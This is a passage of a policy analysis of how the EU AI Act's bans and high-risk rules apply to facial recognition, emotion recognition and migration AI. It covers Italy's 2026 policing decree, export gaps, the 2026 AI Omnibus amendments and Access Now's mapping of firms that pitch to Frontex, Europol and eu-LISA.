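Much depended on how the Commission would interpret the bans, so more than 20 organisations, including Access Now, sent it a joint letter in January 2025, shortly before the bans took effect. Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation* reports that they wanted identification to count as post RBI only if at least 24 hours had passed since the recording. They also wanted the Commission to cover services like Clearview AI and the face search engine PimEyes, which could claim to store only web addresses or biographical details and no facial images. They expected vendors to relabel emotion recognition as a health and safety tool.

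The Commission published its guidelines on 4 February. They are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority, but regulators are likely to follow them. The guidelines gave the groups much of what they wanted on emotion recognition. Under them, an employer cannot use the medical and safety exception for general monitoring of stress or burnout, which would rule out most uses of the stress wristband.

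The Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. It did not adopt the 24-hour rule. A commuter may cross a station in five minutes, so police who analysed the footage 15 minutes later could claim to be using post RBI. This leaves open much of the near-real-time loophole that Access Now had warned about.

### Italy

Italy, previously one of the more cautious countries, is an example of a government deciding to use the exceptions. In June 2026 its government sent parliament a draft decree on AI in policing. According to the explanatory report in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), the aim is to combine effective crime prevention with full protection of fundamental rights and personal data.

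The draft took up all three exceptions. Article 8 covered threats, missing people and victims, and a new article of the code of criminal procedure covered suspects. If police in Rome learned of a planned attack on a railway station, for example, the provincial police chief would send a reasoned request to the public prosecutor. The prosecutor's order would have to specify the purpose, the area, the people sought and a period of up to 15 days, which the prosecutor could renew. Police could compare faces only with images from their own databases or others they had obtained lawfully, not scraped ones.

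In an emergency, police could switch the system on after telling the prosecutor by phone. They would have 24 hours to request approval, and the prosecutor would have another 24 to decide. The AI Act sets no deadline for the decision; that one is an Italian addition. Without approval, police would have to stop using the system and delete the data, and they could not use the results.

Padella (2026), in *AI Act all'italiana*, argued that the 15 renewable days in an early version of the draft amounted to continuous surveillance. The Act sets no maximum number of days, but it requires strict limits, and the objection is persuasive for a busy place. If 100,000 people a day pass through the station, the cameras will scan faces 1.5 million times in 15 days to find perhaps three suspects. Even if the software wrongly flags only one face in 100,000, police will get 15 false alerts. Padella's other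 complaint, that police could start without written authorisation in an emergency, is weaker because the Act allows this.

On 30 July, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces was a prohibited practice, but added that he lacked full information about the Italian debate and didn't want to prejudge it (Adnkronos, *Riconoscimento facciale, Bruxelles*, 2026). He also spoke of a "clear ban" (Sky TG24, *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue*, 2026), and a committee of the Chamber of Deputies postponed its vote on the draft. His remarks were broader than the law, which allows real-time use for three purposes, as set out in *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026). The prime minister's office replied that Italy would continue to respect EU rules.

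The cabinet approved the decree on 4 August with extra safeguards. Police must build a separate database for each authorised use and delete it when the authorisation ends, according to Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026). At marches, stadium events and similar gatherings, they may store video but not process faces in advance. They can run facial recognition on it only after a crime, to confirm the identity of someone they already suspect, and must delete the images after seven days, according to il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister, defended the decree by saying the machine decides nothing and that judicial authorities always check its use.

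It is less clear which authority does the checking. il Giornale describes a double check by prosecutor and judge. Il Post, relying on *Il Sole 24 Ore*, reports that the prosecutor alone would authorise real-time use. It notes that a judge does this in other criminal matters, because the prosecutor represents one side of the case. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled, in an Estonian case about phone records, that a prosecutor who directs an investigation isn't independent enough to authorise access to such data. A suspect whom police had found with real-time RBI could cite that ruling in court, although it wasn't about facial recognition.

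Italy published the decree on 15 September, and it took effect on 30 September (NT+ Diritto, *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale*, 2026). The decree permits police to use real-time facial recognition, but they still need an authorisation for each use. *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026), published the day after the decree took effect, described this legal permission as a deployment.

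Il Post reports that Article 10 of the Italian decree lets police add facial recognition software to existing CCTV systems and activate it after a crime. Campaigners had warned since 2021 that the exceptions would encourage permanent equipment of this kind, and EDRi had suggested in its guide complaining about cameras that authorities equip this way before any specific threat exists.

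## Migration, exports and the 2026 amendments

Article 5 restricts employers and schools more than it restricts border guards and asylum officials. Access Now had been trying to prevent this since May 2022, when it drafted amendments on migration with EDRi, the monitoring group Statewatch, the researcher Petra Molnar and PICUM, a network of organisations that support undocumented migrants.

The Commission's draft classed lie detectors as high-risk, along with any software that assesses the risk a traveller poses or helps officials examine asylum and visa applications. It reasoned that these systems affect people who are often vulnerable and who depend on the authorities' decisions. The campaigners agreed, but thought some of the systems would be unacceptable even with testing and documentation.

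Access Now's *Uses of AI in migration and border control* (2022) called for bans on lie detectors, the profiling of individual migrants and travellers, and forecasts meant to stop people from reaching the EU. It proposed adding other migration forecasts, border surveillance and biometric identification to the high-risk list. It also called for the Act to cover the EU's large migration databases. Article 83 of the draft exempted any AI component that authorities added to these databases before a cut-off date, unless later legislation significantly changed its design or purpose. Access Now warned that the exemption would confirm the idea that the EU applies fundamental rights differently to people on the move.

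### Lie detectors, risk scores and forecasts

The EU had spent more than €340 million on AI for borders by May 2022, according to Statewatch's *EU has spent over 340 million on border AI technology*. It funded iBorderCtrl, a project in which an on-screen avatar questioned travellers while software used their speech and small facial movements to estimate how likely they were to be lying. A similar American system, AVATAR, measures eye movements, pupil dilation and voice quality. The EU's border agency, Frontex, supported AVATAR's development but later called the performance of such systems "dubious" because of the risk of bias.

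The case for banning lie detectors is strong because a frightened asylum seeker may show the same signs as a liar, and even a fairly accurate detector would wrongly flag many honest people. If one traveller in 100 lies, and the software classifies 80 per cent of both liars and honest people correctly, it would flag eight liars and 198 honest people out of 1,000 travellers.

ETIAS, the EU's system for authorising visitors who don't need a visa, assesses individual risk by comparing details such as nationality, education and occupation with risk indicators. Officials derive these indicators partly from past rates of overstaying and refusal. If many people from one city have overstayed, a student from that city could match an indicator without ever having travelled. Access Now and its partners argued that this judges people by characteristics they can't control, which is what discrimination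 law exists to prevent. Leaving ethnicity out of the data doesn't solve the problem, because address or nationality may reveal it.

Governments can answer that officers don't have time to examine every application closely and would otherwise choose whom to question by instinct. A match in ETIAS also doesn't lead to automatic refusal, because a national official has to review the application. That review protects the student only if the official is willing to overrule the system, and applicants can't see the indicators to challenge them.

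The ban on forecasting would have been the hardest to enforce, because it depended on proving what an authority meant to do with a forecast it could lawfully hold. The EU's asylum agency had explored a tool to predict pressure on national asylum systems from past arrivals, social media and asylum decisions. If such a tool predicted 5,000 arrivals on a Greek island next month, one authority could use the forecast to rent beds and another to send boats to turn people back. The campaigners would have allowed the forecast for renting beds, with the safeguards required for high-risk systems, and banned it for turning people back.

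The evidence on identity checks concerned police conduct more than software. Research by two British campaign groups and Queen Mary University of London found that UK police using handheld fingerprint scanners for immigration checks scanned Arabic people at 48 times the rate of white North Europeans. A perfectly accurate scanner wouldn't change this disparity, because officers choose whom to stop. Limits on the stops would do more to reduce it than the AI Act's high-risk duties.

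### What Parliament accepted and the trilogue removed

Access Now, EDRi, PICUM and the Refugee Law Lab launched the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's website on 9 February 2023, according to Scoop's *EU Negotiations On AI Systems Must #ProtectNotSurveil People On The Move*. The coalition pressed MEPs to adopt the migration bans before their committees voted.

The Parliament adopted only some of the campaign's demands. Its June 2023 text banned emotion recognition in border management, which would have covered systems like iBorderCtrl if they inferred a traveller's state of mind. The text did not ban individual risk scoring or forecasts used to stop arrivals, but it added migration forecasting and border surveillance to the high-risk list. In a recital, reproduced in the European Parliament's *AI act*, MEPs wrote that governments must not use AI to evade the Refugee Convention or the principle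 of non-refoulement, which forbids returning people to a country where they would face persecution or torture.

Campaigners again asked for the missing migration bans during the trilogues, in Amnesty International's *Civil society AI Act trilogues statement* (July 2023). The negotiators instead dropped the emotion recognition ban and took forecasting off the high-risk list, but kept the non-binding recital on refugees.

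In Computer Weekly's *EU's AI Act fails to protect the rule of law and civic space*, Green MEP Alexandra Geese blamed the Council for weakening the bans. Police forces had also lobbied. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* quotes an internal document on the European Clearing Board, an informal group set up by senior police officers. According to the document, the board's lobbying "triggered important changes in the Council position", including on whether police must publish the AI systems they use. The final Act contains the exception the board wanted, though lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their success.

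### The rules for migration authorities

Where other laws permit them at all, the Act classes these migration uses as high-risk:

- polygraphs and similar tools;
- assessing the security, health or irregular-migration risk posed by someone who wants to enter or has entered a member state;
- helping to examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence;
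- detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when checking travel documents.

The campaigners had asked for the parts of the migration list on evidence and identification, which the Commission's version did not include. The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition's *A dangerous precedent*, which followed the Parliament's vote of March 2024, still objected that the list excluded forecasting tools, biometric identification and fingerprint scanners. The coalition was right about forecasting, but its complaint about identification is harder to reconcile with the annex, since a scanner that searches a database to identify someone should count as high-risk.

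The Act relaxes one important safeguard for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. Normally, two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. These authorities can skip the double check where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. One practical argument for the exemption is that a small border post may have only one trained officer on duty at night. But a wrong match can lead to someone's detention, and the Act leaves the judgment of what is disproportionate to other laws. The general duty of human oversight still applies.

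The coalition objected most strongly to secrecy in the EU database where providers of high-risk AI systems, and public authorities that use them, must register. Most of the database is public, but entries for policing, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Under *Article 49, EU AI Act* (2024), only the Commission and certain national supervisory authorities can view that section.

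The restricted entries also contain less detail. As Aszódi explains, a provider normally has to describe the information its system uses and how it works, and a public authority has to summarise its assessments of the effects on fundamental rights and data protection. Migration authorities and their suppliers can leave all of this out.

The #ProtectNotSurveil coalition says the exemption will make it impossible for affected people, civil society and journalists to know where authorities use AI. This is slightly overstated, because an authority that uses a high-risk system to help decide an asylum claim must tell the applicant. But nobody outside government can count such systems or compare countries, so a journalist would have to find them one by one.

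Authorities want secrecy because publicity could help people evade controls, and the Act's confidentiality rules protect information whose disclosure would endanger public or national security. If the database revealed that a system flags travellers with one-way tickets, for example, smugglers would tell their customers to buy return tickets. This is a good reason to hide risk indicators, but a much weaker one to hide that a system exists, who built it or whether the authority assessed its effect on people's rights.

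The large databases got extra time to comply with the Act. They include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on people and objects; Eurodac, which stores asylum seekers' fingerprints; and ETIAS. AI components that go into service before 2 August 2027 have until 31 December 2030. Statewatch calls this a total exemption until 2030, but the bans in Article 5 already apply to these systems. The deadline is an improvement on the draft, which could have exempted them indefinitely. Many national authorities share these databases and can't change them quickly, but the systems may process millions of travellers' data before the Act's rules on accuracy and data quality apply.

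Caterina Rodelli of Access Now told Computer Weekly that the Act had created a parallel framework for police and migration authorities. She expected it to harm migrants and racialised people first, and then probably journalists, human rights defenders and political opponents.

### Selling banned systems abroad

An EU company that makes software to infer employees' emotions from webcam footage can sell it for that purpose to a call centre in Manila, but not to one in Lisbon. Article 5 bans companies from placing such a system on the market or putting it into service. The European Union (2024) defined placing on the market as first making a system available on the EU market, and putting into service as supplying it for first use in the EU, so the ban does not cover the sale to Manila.

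The foreign buyer usually falls outside the Act as well. The Act covers deployers established in the EU, and those elsewhere only if the system's output is used in the EU. Whether the Act applies is less clear if the European company runs the software itself for a foreign client, because the company might then count as a deployer.

The Parliament tried to close this gap in June 2023. Amendment 147 in the European Parliament's *Texts adopted* (2023) would have extended the law to providers that market or supply "AI systems referred to in Article 5 outside the Union" if the provider or distributor is located in the EU. The final Act omits that clause from its list of who is covered.

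The clause would have helped most with products that Article 5 bans companies from selling, such as emotion recognition for workplaces. It might have changed little for live facial recognition, because Article 5 restricts only its use by police, not its sale. The clause did not cover high-risk systems, which companies could still have exported without the safeguards they must provide in the EU.

Access Now and the rest of the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition wanted the Act to stop exports of banned systems. They cited evidence that surveillance technology developed in the EU had facilitated human rights violations in China and the occupied Palestinian territories. If the EU considers a use of AI incompatible with fundamental rights, it is hard to explain why its companies should profit from that use elsewhere.

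The main counter-argument is that exports belong under the EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation (EU) 2021/821, which controls goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Exporters need a licence for listed items, including some equipment for intercepting communications. They may also need one for unlisted cyber-surveillance products if the national authority tells them the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a risk through its own checks must notify the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Export authorities have the advantage of being able to look at who is buying and why, while the AI Act's regulators mostly inspect products sold in Europe.

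The dual-use regulation leaves out much of what Article 5 of the AI Act bans. It defines cyber-surveillance items as those specially designed for covert surveillance of people through data from information and telecommunication systems. Some facial recognition may meet that definition, particularly if it analyses stored video. Openly installed cameras may not, and emotion recognition in a call centre almost certainly doesn't. Even where the regulation applies, it requires a licence rather than banning the sale, and national authorities decide whether to grant it.

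### The AI Omnibus

In November 2025, before most of the AI Act's high-risk duties had taken effect, the Commission proposed changing them in the AI Omnibus, a regulation to simplify and delay parts of the Act. Article 49(2) of the 2024 Act required providers that exempt their own systems from the high-risk duties to register that decision in the EU database. The Commission also wanted to abolish this requirement.

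Access Now's *A call to EU legislators*, a February 2026 letter from 52 organisations and eight individuals, urged the Parliament and governments to keep the registration requirement. Signatories included the European consumer organisation BEUC and Norway's equality ombud. They argued that without registration, regulators would not know how many companies had exempted themselves, and would not notice if one country had 3,000 exemptions and another had six. They also argued that companies that wrongly claimed the exemption could undercut those that followed the rules.

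The Commission wanted to reduce companies' costs, but by its own estimate registration took at most two and a half hours and cost €100 per company. Providers would still have had to document their reasoning and show it to regulators on request, but this is a poor substitute for registration because regulators can't request documents from companies they don't know about.

The registration was always less useful for watching border authorities, because exempted systems for policing and migration go into the restricted section, which only officials can see. But most individual risk scoring involves profiling, so providers shouldn't be able to claim the exemption for it.

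The Parliament and Council agreed on the Omnibus on 7 May 2026, keeping the registration requirement but reducing the information providers must register. Providers no longer have to state publicly why they consider a system exempt or in which member states they sell it, according to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by Access Now and eight other groups. Without the list of member states, the public can no longer compare countries in the way the letter had described.

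The deal also postponed the duties for high-risk systems listed in the Act's annex, including systems used in migration and policing, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) says the delay is meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures are in place. This is a fair argument, since companies can't easily follow unfinished technical standards. EDRi and its partners replied that the EU should have supplied guidance and resources instead of reopening the law.

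They also warned that the delay gives companies a reason to sell systems early. A system on the market before the new deadline may escape the high-risk duties unless someone substantially modifies it. For systems that public authorities use, the duties apply by 2 August 2030 even without such a modification. A border authority that installs a lie detector in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before having to comply.

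The Omnibus added two prohibitions to Article 5, on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The nine groups agreed that these harms are severe but objected to the procedure, because the Act has its own process for reviewing the bans. They also asked why lawmakers had again ignored emotion recognition in migration and policing, and exports of banned systems. Lack of time does not explain the omission, since lawmakers extended Article 5 within months when they agreed on a harm.

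The groups urged MEPs to reject the Omnibus, but the European Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council adopted it on 29 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The EU published it in the Official Journal on 24 July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and it entered into force three days later, according to Ombudsman Malta's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force* (2026).

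### The companies that pitch to border agencies

During the Omnibus negotiations, Access Now was also studying the companies that want to sell surveillance technology to the EU. Its *From cooperation to complicity*, published in March 2026, lists those that had presented products at industry events held by three EU agencies: Frontex, the police agency Europol, and eu-LISA, which runs the migration databases. The agencies set the themes and choose the participants from companies that respond to an open call.

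The research covers eu-LISA's events from 2017 to 2025, Frontex's from 2020 to 2025 and two years of Europol's. Most of the information came from public sources, but investigative journalists obtained the Europol details. The Heinrich Böll Foundation, affiliated with Germany's Green party, supported the project.

Access Now found more than 450 companies and more than 600 products or services. Most presentations covered technology for "seamless" airport travel, such as biometric gates and remote biometric identification, or mobile scanners for border patrols. Many others, especially those for Frontex, covered drones, zeppelins and other aerial surveillance. A third large group covered tools that analyse data to produce assessments or predictions, including migration forecasts, which the AI Act doesn't class as high-risk. Most companies attended only a few events, but Airbus, Idemia, Leonardo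 and Thales attended repeatedly, as did consultancies such as Accenture and Deloitte.

Access Now describes these companies as "powering the EU's war on migrants", but their attendance doesn't prove this. It mapped pitches rather than contracts, and acknowledges that a pitch doesn't necessarily lead to a purchase. It also claims that companies get more than their fair share of time with policymakers, but it did not count the agencies' meetings with NGOs for comparison.

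The list is useful all the same, because the Transparency Register shows companies' meetings with the Commission but not with Frontex, Europol or eu-LISA.
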